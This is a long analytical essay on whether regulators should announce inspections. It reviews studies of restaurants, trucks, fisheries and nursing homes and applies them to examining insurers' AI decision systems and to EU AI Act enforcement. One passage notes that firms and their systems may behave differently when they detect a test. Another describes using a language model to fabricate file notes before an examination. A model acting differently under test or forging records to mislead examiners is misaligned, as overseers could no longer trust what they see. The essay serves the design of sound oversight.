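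For years, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors have usually arrived unannounced at American factories, while foreign factories have had up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). The agency conducts about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year. It found deficiencies more than twice as often abroad, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025).

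The foreign plants' higher rate is probably due to their having more problems, or to the FDA picking riskier ones to visit, rather than to notice helping inspectors find problems. Without weeks to prepare, these plants would probably have looked even worse, but we can't tell from the two rates how much worse.

An FDA pilot programme in India and China could provide a better comparison. It began in 2014, stopped in 2015 and restarted in 2021 with money from Congress, according to Big Law Reporter's *FDA plans more surprise checks at overseas plants*. NSF's *US FDA* (2025) dates the current inspections in India from March 2022 and those in China from July 2023. By May 2024 the agency had made 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 unannounced.

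Even a careful comparison of the Indian inspections would detect only a large effect, because the FDA announced just 20 of them. If half of those 20 had found serious problems, the share among the unannounced inspections would have to differ by about 24 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The comparison would also depend on how the FDA chose which plants to notify in advance. If it notified the plants it trusted, the results would have the same flaw as the figures for foreign and domestic plants.

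In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would extend unannounced inspections to more foreign plants, partly to treat foreign and American companies the same. Equal treatment is a reasonable argument for unannounced inspections even if they find no more violations than announced ones. However, the agency may not have enough staff to expand them. RAPS's *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections* mentions a backlog of about 2,000 drug plants in the United States and more than 340 in India and China.

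### How people behave when someone is watching

Two further studies measured what firms and public bodies did under observation, without relying on what inspectors wrote down.

The first concerns air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency allows some monitoring stations to take measurements only every sixth day. Zou (2021), as summarised by Makofske, used satellite data to compare pollution near those stations on monitored and unmonitored days, and found that it was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. Local governments were also more likely to issue air-quality advisories on those days, which suggests that they were trying to improve the readings. The effect is small, perhaps because much of the pollution comes from sources that nobody can shut off for a day, but it is a clear example of people behaving differently on monitored days.

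The second study suggests that surprise inspections have a limit because staff take more care once inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, surveys them without notice every 18 to 36 months. Barnett and colleagues (2017) compared about 245,000 admissions during survey weeks with 1.46 million admissions to the same 1,984 hospitals in the three weeks before and after. According to Hinchcliff and colleagues, patients admitted during survey weeks were slightly but significantly less likely to die within 30 days.

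An unannounced inspector who stays for a week will therefore see ordinary conduct only until staff learn of the visit, maybe for the first few hours. Records that staff made before the inspector arrived do not have this problem, provided that nobody has altered them. Hinchcliff and colleagues note that staff can also be tipped off before an unannounced survey.

### When surprise reveals more

Surprise inspections find more violations when a firm could have used advance notice to hide them and had a reason to do so. Together, these conditions explain most of the results. Hiding a violation here includes fixing it only for the day of the inspection.

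Both conditions have to hold. Suppose a surprise visit to a firm would find 100 faults. With notice, the firm has time to hide 40 of them, and it takes the trouble to hide half of those. An announced inspection then finds 80, so surprise finds 25 percent more. More generally, if *h* is the share of faults that the firm has time to hide and *e* is the share of those that it does hide, surprise finds this many times as many violations as an announced visit:

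1 ÷ (1 − *h* × *e*)

If either share is zero, advance notice makes no difference. In Las Vegas, the restaurants inspected first received 21 percent more penalty points than the later ones, so the later ones avoided about 17 percent of the points they would otherwise have received.

| Comparison | Could the firm hide the faults in time? | Did it have a reason to? | Extra violations found by surprise |
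|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | Probably many of them, with months to prepare | Hardly, because the results were confidential | No clear difference |
| Las Vegas, quickly fixable faults | Yes | Yes, a public grade and possible closure | 18% to 26% |
| Las Vegas, slow faults | No | Yes | About 5%, possibly none |
| Maricopa County, five tested faults | Yes | Yes, reports online and possible suspension | About twice as many |

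The evidence is better for the first condition than for the second. In Las Vegas the same inspectors visited the same restaurants, and the gap was mostly in faults that staff could fix quickly. The main evidence for the second condition is only the contrast between Danish hospitals and American kitchens, which differ in many other ways. Fiene's child care centres offer some support, since those with the most to hide did worst without notice. No study has varied the consequences of an inspection while holding everything else constant.

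The Dutch nursing homes do not fit this pattern well. They presumably wanted to look good to their regulator, yet unannounced inspections found no additional risks. Perhaps the inspectors looked at things such as staffing levels, which a home can't easily improve for a visit, or perhaps there were too few homes to detect a difference.

The formula also assumes that inspectors find faults equally well with or without an appointment. An appointment can help, because the right manager is in the building and the documents are ready. Klerks et al. and the Australian reviewers both favour announced visits for judging how an institution is organised, so surprise visits could find less when that is the purpose. In the Danish trial, however, surveyors who arrived early reported no trouble finding records or staff.

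The more time a firm has before an inspection, the more faults it can hide. In 84 minutes, a restaurant can get its cooks to wash their hands but can't replace a drain. Insurers normally get 60 days, which would be long enough for a restaurant to replace the drain too. An inspection announced that far ahead would miss the fault, but the restaurant would have fixed it.

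## Do surprise inspections make firms comply better?

A regulator may care more about preventing violations than finding them. The fear of inspection can deter firms only if they know something about the regulator's plans, which is why some of the evidence on prevention favours giving notice.

### When to announce and when to keep quiet

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) shows that whether police should tell drivers which stretches of road they are patrolling depends on how costly it is to catch speeders. If patrols are so rare that drivers would risk speeding anywhere if the locations were secret, the police should announce them and at least slow the traffic there. If patrols are common enough to slow traffic everywhere, the police should keep the locations secret. Lazear applies the same logic to exams. Students who find learning hard do better if they know exactly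 what the test requires, whereas abler students learn more if the requirements are vague.

Suppose a firm saves $10,000 a month by skipping a safety check that the law requires, and pays a penalty of $60,000 whenever an inspector catches it. Each month the regulator inspects one firm in twelve without notice, chosen at random from all firms, including those it has just inspected. A firm that skips the check can expect to pay 60,000 ÷ 12 = $5,000 a month in penalties, which is less than it saves, so it skips the check all year. If the regulator publishes the dates in advance, the firm does the check in the month of its inspection and skips it in the other eleven. That is still poor compliance, but it is better than the surprise inspections achieved.

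With three times as many inspectors, the regulator could inspect one firm in four each month. The expected penalty would rise to $15,000, and secret inspections would make the firm do the check all year. Announced ones would do so for only about three months. In general, a firm complies with a rule under secret inspections if

chance of inspection × penalty > saving from breaking the rule

so tripling the penalty would work as well as tripling the number of inspectors.

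The case for secret inspections is stronger when firms differ in how much they save by skipping the check. If one firm in five saves less than $5,000 a month, secret inspections at the lower rate keep those firms compliant all year. Firms as a group then do the check in 20 percent of the months when they should, compared with about 8 percent when inspection dates are announced.

The example assumes that the firm understands the rule, knows the odds and can start or stop complying from one month to the next. It also assumes that an inspector sees only what the firm is doing during the inspection. But an examiner who reads a year of an insurer's claims can discover in December what the insurer did in March. If each month of violations carries its own penalty, the regulator loses nothing by announcing the date of such an examination, as long as the insurer can't alter or withhold the records.

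### Restaurants with an appointment

In 2010 the Salt Lake Valley Health Department in Utah randomly assigned restaurants either to announced inspections or to its usual unannounced ones. In the announced group, the odds of a personal hygiene violation fell by 89 percent and those of a dirty equipment violation by 81 percent, after adjustment for differences such as the type of food, the season and the inspector. If half the restaurants had a hygiene violation beforehand, an 89 percent fall in the odds would leave about 10 percent with one afterwards. The restaurants with unannounced inspections showed no significant change.

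Random assignment is a strength, but this was a pilot, and the effects are suspiciously large. Restaurant staff in Las Vegas also seem to have fixed hygiene and cleanliness problems at short notice, so the drop is good evidence of better everyday conduct only if the inspectors who measured it arrived unannounced. Otherwise, restaurants may only have cleaned up for the inspection.

A programme in Minneapolis makes it easier to separate the two, because inspectors followed each announced visit with a surprise one within a year. They began the announced visit by interviewing the manager about the hazards in that kitchen. Reske, Jenkins and colleagues analysed 1,314 inspections between 2001 and 2003 in *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program*. The table gives the percentage of inspections that found each fault in restaurants that had an announced visit.

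| Fault | Surprise visits before | Announced visits | Surprise visits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager lacks knowledge of food safety | 43% | 46% | 30% |
| Risk of cross-contamination between foods | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Premises not clean | 51% | 12% | 40% |
| Dirty surfaces that don't touch food | 45% | 11% | 34% |

Managers who didn't know the rules did no better for having an appointment, but fewer of them failed on the next surprise visit, after the interview. Dirt mostly disappeared for the announced visit and had largely returned by the next one. (Inspectors may also have overlooked some dirt on announced visits, because they were there mainly to teach.)

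Inspectors found no significant change in managers' knowledge or in cross-contamination over the same period at restaurants that had no announced visit. Those restaurants did become cleaner, so the announced visits probably did not cause the lasting part of the improvement in cleanliness at the restaurants that received them.

The design is weaker than Salt Lake's. Inspectors had some choice over which restaurants to visit first, and those that got an announced visit were larger and had more violations to begin with. Some may have been recovering from an unusually bad period. Food temperatures, which matter a great deal for safety, did not improve. Complaints from the public rose after the announced visits, from about 26 to 39 per 1,000 restaurant-months. Reske and colleagues suggest that managers may have learned to report suspected illness, and note that larger restaurants attract more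 complaints. But size can't easily explain why complaints rose within the same group of restaurants.

Teaching explains the improvement in Minneapolis better than advance notice does. An inspector could hold the same interview on a surprise visit, but the manager might not be there.

### Truck inspections with a published date

American truck drivers can face a roadside inspection at any time of year. The authorities also run short blitzes, in which they inspect far more trucks than usual. Gordon (2022) reports in *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz* that the federal agency responsible announces three of its four yearly blitzes months ahead.

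Balthrop (2023), in *How do trucking companies respond to announced versus unannounced safety crackdowns?*, used nearly 10 million inspections from 2012 to 2016 to compare announced and unannounced inspection blitzes. Companies that could comply cheaply, and would lose a lot by keeping their trucks off the road, improved their compliance before and during announced blitzes. Unannounced blitzes had no effect on compliance.

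The improvements were small. Gordon reports that maintenance violations fell by 1.8 percent over the two months around a blitz that focused on equipment. Violations by drivers, such as driving for too many hours, fell by 1.2 percent around a blitz that focused on drivers, but only for two weeks. The difference in duration makes sense because a new brake pad keeps working after the inspectors leave, while a driver has to keep to the legal hours every day.

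Between 14 and 16 percent of single-truck companies stayed off the road during announced inspection blitzes, and the trucks that inspectors saw were newer than usual. An earlier version of the research put the share at about 5 percent, according to the Canadian Trucking Alliance's *Announced Truck Inspection Campaigns Make Lasting Gains*. This avoidance makes the blitzes look more effective than they are, because violations per inspected truck will fall if the worst trucks stay home, even if nobody repairs anything.

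Maintenance improved at least 30 days before a blitz, when owners had no reason to park their trucks, so avoidance can't easily explain the improvement. More likely, companies were preparing for the inspections, especially those with large fleets, which improved most. Large fleets also matter most for safety, because the largest 1 percent of companies drove 59 percent of the miles in 2016. Teaching probably contributed little to the improvement, since most of these companies presumably already knew that their brakes had to work.

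The study is observational, but it is very large and is one of the few to compare announced and unannounced campaigns directly. Still, it doesn't show that surprise fails to deter. Truckers could not prepare for an unannounced blitz before it started, and a blitz lasts only about three days. The permanent risk of a surprise inspection is a different threat, and truckers faced it in every week the study covered. The announced blitzes also involved some surprise, because a large fleet knew the dates but not which of its trucks inspectors would stop.

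### Fewer injuries after workplace inspections

Inspectors normally arrive at American workplaces unannounced, because the law forbids advance notice in most cases. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors had selected at random with 409 similar workplaces that were not selected.

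After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent, according to *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the Department of Labor's review of the study. The researchers found no effect on jobs, sales or firm survival. They measured injuries from workers' compensation claims, so the result does not depend on what inspectors chose to record.

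The inspectors chose workplaces at random from a list, but the researchers did not have that list, so they had to build a comparison group by matching on features such as industry and region. The Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as moderate. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes the comparison fairly convincing.

This study compares inspection with no inspection, so it can't isolate the effect of surprise. An inspector may have pointed out a hazard that the owner had overlooked, ordered a repair, or imposed a fine that made the owner worry about the next visit. Only the last is deterrence, and an announced inspection could have produced all three.

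A trial in Hamilton, Ontario, suggests that extra inspections don't always help. In *Restaurant Inspection Frequency and Food Safety Compliance*, Newbold, McKeary and colleagues describe how the city randomly assigned high-risk food premises to three, four or five routine inspections in 2006. Inspectors found 0.16, 0.19 and 0.21 critical faults per inspection in the three groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody had told the operators about the extra inspections, and most didn't notice them. Many premises received fewer inspections than planned, and the researchers moved these to a lower group, which undid part of the randomisation. But the result fits the truck study, since a higher risk of inspection can't deter people who don't know about it.

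### Predictable and random timing

Some newer experiments vary how easily people can predict an inspection. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, in September, when it reproduces. During the 2015 ban, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (*Slippery Fish*, 2022) randomly assigned groups of market vendors to different inspection schedules. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a regular schedule and 44 on days that varied from week to week. The fine was $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers also sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake, to measure sales that inspectors missed.

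Enforcement reduced illegal fish sales, but regular visits became less effective as vendors learned the schedule and sold on other days or in other markets. They also learned to hide the fish and sell it to customers who asked. An earlier version of the paper, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), reports that hiding was about 3.5 times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other arrangement.

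Frequent visits worked less well than infrequent ones. Each visit reminded vendors of the risk, but it also gave them another chance to learn what inspectors overlooked. The experiment covered only one month, and in the researchers' simulations frequent visits work better in the long run, once vendors have no more tricks to learn. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports in *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile* that the fisheries service has since made its enforcement less predictable.

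A trial in Rajasthan, India, tested the effect of predictable locations rather than predictable days. According to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, researchers randomly chose 123 of 183 police stations to run checkpoints for drunk drivers. Some stations kept the checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) found in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* that rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 percent and night-time deaths by 25 percent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, probably because drivers learned where they were and took another road. In Lazear's model, an announced patrol slows the drivers who pass it, but that does little good if drivers can easily avoid it.

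Unannounced inspections can still be predictable. Inspectors of US nursing homes give no warning, but they tend to return after a similar interval each time. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches. Patients' survival follows the same pattern. The researchers estimate that making the timing unpredictable would raise effort as much as increasing the number of inspections by 10 percent; their estimate in an earlier version was 12 percent. Both figures come from a model fitted to the homes' behaviour under the existing schedule, since no regulator has yet tried unpredictable timing on them.

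Inspections prompt extra effort, but not all of it improves care. Nursing homes respond by improving their staffing, but also by admitting fewer patients and temporarily discharging more, according to Chen and Dillender's *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*.

Truckers seem to relax after an inspection too. A truck that passes a thorough inspection can get a sticker that spares it another one for three months, and inspectors generally prefer trucks they haven't seen for a while. *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?* (Liang, 2023) tracked individual trucks through more than two decades of records and found that their accident rate rose by 44.6 percent immediately after an inspection. In states with less predictable inspection schedules, the rate rose less or even fell.

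Part of this jump may exist because a truck that has just crashed is off the road and can't be inspected, which would make the period before an inspection look unusually safe. Liang got similar results when excluding trucks that needed repairs after a serious accident, but this may not remove the problem entirely. The comparison between states is also weaker evidence than the Chilean and Indian experiments, because states differ in more than their inspection schedules.

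Accidents rose after truck inspections, while injuries fell after workplace inspections in California. This may be because a machine guard, once fitted, protects workers without further effort, whereas a truck driver has to choose to be careful on every trip. If so, predictable timing does the most harm where compliance depends on daily effort.

### Choosing notice to suit the violation

Firms break some rules because they misunderstand them and others because breaking them is profitable. Announced inspections suit misunderstood rules, since a manager can read the requirements, gather the right staff and ask the inspector questions. When firms understand a rule and evade it, unannounced inspections are a better fit. For example, teaching a fish vendor about the hake ban would achieve little if the vendor already hides the hake under the counter.

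A regulator often won't know which kind of violation it is dealing with, but visiting the same firms both with and without notice, as Minneapolis did, can help. If a fault is still there on the announced visit, the firm probably doesn't understand the rule or couldn't fix the problem in time. If the fault disappears for the announced visit and then returns, the firm understands the rule well enough.

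A regulator can also publish its standards and the season in which it will inspect, but withhold the date. In the earlier example, inspecting one firm in twelve each month deterred nobody. If the regulator instead announces that it will do all the year's inspections in a five-month season, it can inspect one firm in five each month, which raises the expected monthly penalty to $12,000. The firm saves only $10,000 by skipping the check, so it complies for all five months, rather than the one month it would comply if it knew the exact date. The regulator needs no more inspectors to do this.

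This works only if a firm can be selected again after an inspection. If one visit exempted it for the rest of the season, it would then stop doing the check and comply for an average of three months instead of five. Inspecting only during a season is not enough for a rule that matters all year, unless compliance lasts, as a repaired brake does, or examiners can check the other seven months from records.

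Publishing the standards is different from publishing what inspectors will check. Firms that know exactly what an inspection will cover may prepare for that and neglect everything else, which is the worry about exams that Lazear began with. In the truck blitzes, the agency deals with this by letting inspectors check anything the rules cover, even though it announces a focus such as wheels and tires.

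## Deciding what notice to give when the subject is software

NAIC normally expects 60 days' notice, except when a company might destroy records if warned or when delay would harm policyholders. An insurer can get more than 60 days if it shows a clear need. The handbook's chapter on scheduling exempts no-knock examinations from a state's examination schedule but sets out no separate steps for conducting them.

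State law may leave less room. Missouri sets the same 60 days but lets its director shorten them. NCOIL's model law would require the commissioner to announce a targeted examination "in no case later than 60 days" before it starts, and that clause has no exception. Other provisions allow immediate action when extraordinary circumstances put consumers at risk. A commissioner could rely on those provisions, but the insurer could reasonably object.

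Both of NAIC's exceptions are hard to apply to software. Many computer systems automatically delete their logs after a set time, so records can disappear during the 60 days even if nobody at the company acts on the notice.

The exception for delay could apply to almost any AI decision system. In the imagined case, the insurer's model recommends about 8,200 more denials in 60 days. If one in ten is wrong, about 820 patients are affected. If that were enough to justify skipping notice, no insurer with such a model would ever receive it. It seems more sensible to require evidence of a particular fault, such as several confirmed complaints with the same cause.

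### Four things a regulator can withhold

Notice covers more than the date of an examination, which is what people usually think of. A regulator can also withhold the sample, the questions it wants to answer, or the fact that it is testing the firm at all.

If examiners withhold the date, they can see how employees work on an ordinary day. They can sit next to someone reviewing the model's recommendations and see which programs are open. This kind of surprise also has the greatest drawbacks. The engineer who knows how to extract the claims data may be on holiday. The model may belong to a vendor whose contract forbids the insurer to show it to anyone, and arriving unannounced doesn't change that. NCOIL would require insurers to provide details of vendors' models on request, but suggests phasing this in over 12 to 18 months so that insurers can change their contracts.

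Withholding the list of sampled files until the examiners arrive has almost no downside. The NAIC lets the examiner in charge name the files either before the team arrives or on arrival. Suppose the examiners want to read 100 of the insurer's 50,000 denials. If they send the list three weeks ahead, one employee could add missing notes and rewrite vague reasons in all 100 files in about 50 hours. If they name the files on arrival, the employee would have to tidy all 50,000 in advance, which would take about twelve years.

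AI weakens this protection, because a language model could write a plausible review note for every one of the 50,000 files overnight. To catch that, examiners need to know what the files contained before the insurer heard about the examination.

The questions are harder to keep secret. NAIC's notice letter states the scope of the examination, and NCOIL's must also give the reasons for it. An insurer learns little from a letter that mentions "claims handling", but if the letter mentions "denials for missing documentation", it might go straight to the scanner that drops the second page of every fax. Future patients would benefit, because the insurer might fix the scanner two months sooner, but an insurer that fixes it quietly may never look for the patients it has already turned down. NCOIL's model law protects voluntary internal audits from compulsory disclosure, so the insurer could even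 investigate the fault and keep the resulting documents from the department.

A regulator can also hide the test itself, because firms and their systems may behave differently when they detect one. Its staff could apply for jobs under invented names, or send a lender pairs of applications that differ in one detail, and record the answers. Hiring software is the easiest to test this way because anyone can apply for a job, but the regulator should withdraw its invented applicants before they take interviews from real ones. A test claim to a health insurer needs a policy, a doctor and a medical record. Filing a false claim is also normally a crime, so the regulator would need clear legal authority.

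### What an insurer could change in 60 days

Surprise inspections seem to find more when a firm given notice would have both the time and a reason to hide its faults. In software, some faults take far longer to hide than others.

Past decisions are the safest evidence. The insurer can't undo a denial it issued in March, and it can change the record only by falsifying it, which is much more serious than having a poor model. Anyone who compared the file with the patient's letter, the doctor's copy of the medical record or the vendor's logs could also expose the falsification.

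After the notice arrives, the insurer can lawfully reopen old denials and pay them. This helps patients, and it doesn't mislead examiners as long as the file still shows the original denial and the payment date. The department should choose a review period that ends before it sends the notice, so that the notice can't influence the original decisions.

The live model is much easier to change. Suppose it gives each claim a score from 0 to 1 and recommends denial above 0.7. An engineer can raise this threshold to 0.8 in a minute, without installing a new version, and lower it again when the examiners leave. Current decisions alone would make the insurer look unusually generous. But if the decision files record the scores, examiners can see that the model recommended denying claims scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 until the week of the letter and then stopped. Examiners therefore have reason to request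 some decisions from after the notice too, and to keep them separate from the main sample.

Human review is nearly as easy to improve for a short time. If employees spend an average of 20 seconds on each of the day's 200 recommendations, the work takes 67 minutes. If they spend five minutes on each, it takes nearly 17 hours, which is enough work for about two full-time employees. An insurer might not want to pay for that all year, but it could easily assign two people while examiners are in the building. If the system records when an employee opens and closes each file, examiners can check how long reviews took before anyone knew about the examination.

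Some influences on a decision leave no record in the official system. An employee may paste medical notes into a public chatbot and copy its answer into the file, or a manager may tell the team in a meeting to overrule no more than five recommendations a week. The insurer can end either practice the day it receives notice of an examination. Examiners might still find out from interviews, emails or payments for software, but they are much more likely to if they arrive unannounced and ask employees to show them what they are doing.

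Sixty days' notice is less useful to an insurer that doesn't know what is wrong with its system. In the scanner example, the managers believe the system works, so they would have to find the fault before they could fix or hide it. If the notice prompts them to find it, patients benefit.

### Preserving the records

A preservation order forbids a firm from deleting or altering specified records. A department could send one with the notice letter, and the order could cover the decision files, logs, settings and every model version the insurer used during the review period.

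Suppose the insurer's system deletes detailed logs after 90 days, and the examiners arrive 60 days after the letter. By then, only the last 30 days of logs from before the letter remain. If the insurer had turned off automatic deletion when the letter arrived, the examiners would have all 90 days.

Model versions need the same protection, because installing a new version can overwrite the old one and make it impossible to rerun past decisions. If a vendor hosts the model, the insurer has to get the vendor to keep the old version. This may be impossible when the system uses a general-purpose model from a large developer that retires old versions on its own timetable. In that case, the order should at least cover the version's exact name, the instructions the insurer gave the model, and the model's inputs and outputs.

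Telling a company to stop deleting records costs far less than a raid. If each decision file is 20 megabytes, mostly scanned medical records, 50,000 files take up one terabyte, which costs around $20 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. A raid needs several examiners, someone who can copy computer systems properly, and possibly a court hearing. Yet the NAIC's 2017 list of what the notice letter should include covers office space and supplies but not an instruction to stop deleting records.

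A department can also ask the insurer to send hashes of its records on the first day and the files later. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file of any size, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. If the examiners compute the hashes again from the files and they match, the files haven't changed in between. The department doesn't need to hold any medical data in the meantime. The hashes can't show that the files were genuine to begin with, so it would be better still if insurers sent hashes every month, before anybody suspects anything.

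A company that would forge its files during a notice period could also forge them in the hours after a preservation order arrives. But the order does make missing records harder to excuse. If logs disappear after it arrives, the firm can't defend the loss as routine deletion, because it has broken the order and the department can punish it for that alone. When a department already has good reason to suspect forgery, it should arrive without warning and copy the records itself.

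The order should also require the firm to keep the records in a form that it can search and copy. NCOIL lets an insurer withhold electronic records that it identifies as "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost", and an insurer might say that about logs it has moved to an old backup.

### Choosing what to withhold

The right kind of surprise depends on what the examiners want to know:

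| Question | What to withhold | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Were past decisions correct? | The sample | A review period that ends before the notice |
| Are the files genuine? | The sample, and the date if forgery is suspected | Preserved records or hashes |
| How carefully do employees usually review recommendations? | Usually nothing | Time records from before the notice |
| Do employees use tools that leave no record? | The date | Interviews at their desks |
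| How does the live model treat applicants? | The fact that there is a test | Legal authority to submit invented applications |

Most questions in an ordinary examination concern past decisions. For these, a department can usually give the full 60 days' notice, as long as it preserves the records on the first day and doesn't name the sample until its examiners arrive. Announcing the date does little harm, and it gives the insurer time to get the right data and people ready.

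Withholding the date is worth the trouble mainly when the department suspects forgery, or when it cares about conduct that the system doesn't record. If a firm doesn't log how long its employees spend on each recommendation, for example, a surprise visit may be the only way to see them at work. Half a day would be enough for this, and the department could review the files later.

A department that uses several kinds of surprise has to order them carefully, because each step makes the firm more alert. Test applications come first, while the firm suspects nothing. Any unannounced visit comes next, followed by the notice letter and the preservation order if the department hasn't already copied the records. The examiners name the sample last. Starting with the letter would spoil the test applications, because the firm would be watching for them.

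### Unannounced inspections in the European Union

European product inspectors already have most of the powers that such a sequence would need. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which governs checks on products already on the market, requires every member state to give its inspectors the power to make unannounced on-site inspections, enter business premises and demand documents wherever the company stores them. Inspectors can also obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, which comes close to the hidden test described above. They must use these powers in proportion to the harm, and a member state may require them to ask a court first.

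The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, relies on the same powers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and extended the powers to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office supervises companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. If a developer sold a hiring assistant built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the developer, while national authorities would supervise an unrelated employer that used the assistant.

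The AI Office can inspect a company on site or remotely. On site, its officials can enter premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. Sealing helps prevent forgery but does little to protect records on a server in another country. The AI Office can also issue what amounts to a preservation order, requiring a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance. The standard list of powers for national inspectors doesn't include such orders, so whether they can issue them depends on other law.

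The AI Office must notify a company when it opens a formal investigation, but it may use its inspection powers before then, so it can still arrive without warning. It must tell the national authority before it inspects, which adds another possible source of leaks.

A company that refuses an inspection the AI Office has ordered by formal decision faces penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day it continues to refuse. The AI Office can fine a company for refusing to retain data, but the regulation doesn't list that refusal as a ground for daily penalties.

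Enforcement of most of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), but the main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, an inspector could check whether hiring software does something the law prohibits outright, but couldn't penalise the company under the AI Act for poor logs or weak human oversight.

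Even after those dates, the European Union's rules for high-risk systems will mostly not cover a system that was already on the market unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for use by public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A company could therefore benefit from showing that its hiring software is old and little changed. Inspectors would need dated versions of the model to check this, which is another reason to preserve them.

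### Waiting for a warrant in London

The British investigation of Cambridge Analytica in 2018 shows how a regulator can lose the advantage of surprise by demanding records before seeking a warrant. The company was a political consultancy accused of using data taken from millions of Facebook users. On 7 March, Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, who enforced data protection law, demanded access to its records. The company didn't respond by the deadline, so she decided to seek a warrant, according to her office's statement *ICO seeks warrant to access Cambridge Analytica systems* (2018).

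Civil Service World's *ICO promises to ‘invoke all our powers’ in Cambridge Analytica probe* reports that Cambridge Analytica missed a 6pm deadline for giving access to its servers. By then, Facebook had hired its own consultants to audit the company, and they stood down only when Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham's office asked them to.

A judge granted the warrant on 23 March, five days after Denham said on live television that she would seek one, according to Channel 4's *Court decision on Cambridge Analytica* (2018). Investigators entered the offices that evening. DW reported that the warrant had been delayed by 24 hours.

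The company had 16 days between the demand and the search, and for about five of them it could have learned from television that a search was likely. Even if it deleted nothing, investigators could no longer assume that its records were intact. An enforceable preservation order on 7 March would have made any deletion easier to punish, though it would not have stopped a determined company from deleting records. Denham asked Parliament for stronger powers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and the ICO*.

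The AI Office should be able to avoid part of this delay. Where national law requires a court's permission, it can apply as a precaution, before the company has refused anything. The judge must decide promptly. The judge may check that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. A regulator with this option should get permission before it speaks to the company or to journalists.

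### What inspectors found at Foodinho

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected an AI decision system that Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, used to score its couriers, offer them shifts and assign orders. In 2021 the authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million after finding that the company had not properly explained the system to couriers, had not made sure that its results were accurate, and gave couriers no adequate way to have a person review a decision.

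The authority opened a second investigation into Foodinho after a courier died in a road accident during a delivery and the company sent an automatic message deactivating his account. In 2024 it fined the company €5 million for unlawfully handling the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Foodinho sent the same standard message to every courier whose account it blocked, and couriers still had no proper way to contest automated decisions. The app also shared their location with other companies without their knowledge. It tracked them when they weren't working and, until August 2023, even when the app was closed.

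Couriers could see that they had lost their accounts or were getting worse shifts. They could hardly have known that the app was sending out their location while it was closed, so a regulator that waited for complaints might never have heard about it. The tracking stopped sometime between the courier's death in 2022 and the fine in 2024, and an inspector who first looked at the live app in September 2023 would have been too late to see it. Old versions of the app and old data could still have revealed it.

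We can't tell from these cases whether surprise helped. The missing explanations and the lack of human review were part of how Foodinho ran its business, and a company can't easily hide that it has no review procedure. The second fine suggests that inspecting a company once is not enough to make it fix everything.

### Scheduled audits of AI developers

Legislators have mostly chosen scheduled checks for developers of the most advanced AI models. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of such models, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer will know roughly when its audit is due, but the auditor could still choose not to disclose in advance which records it will sample or what detailed questions it will ask.

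A draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The evaluators would be there all year, so there would be no date to announce, and a company would struggle to stay on its best behaviour for that long. But the evaluators might come to see the company's habits as normal. Permanent staff also cost more than visits, so this approach suits a handful of large developers better than the hundreds of insurers and thousands of employers that use their models.

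## Requesting the records and checking that they are complete

To draw a sample, examiners need a list of every decision the firm made in the review period, and usually only the firm can produce one. They get it with a data call, a formal demand that specifies the records, their format and the deadline. A regulator can send a data call to one insurer or to every insurer in the state.

### What a data call contains

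The NAIC handbook includes a worked example for complaints. The insurer fills in nine fields for each complaint, including a tracking number, the date received, the reason, the resolution and the response date. The handbook sets a data type and length for each field so that files from different insurers have the same format. An examiner can subtract the date received from the response date to see how long the insurer took to answer each complaint it received that year.

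Examiners used to ask for similar lists as printouts. With a data file, they can test every record instead of a sample. The NAIC admits, though, that many of the tests it suggests are theoretical and untried in the field.

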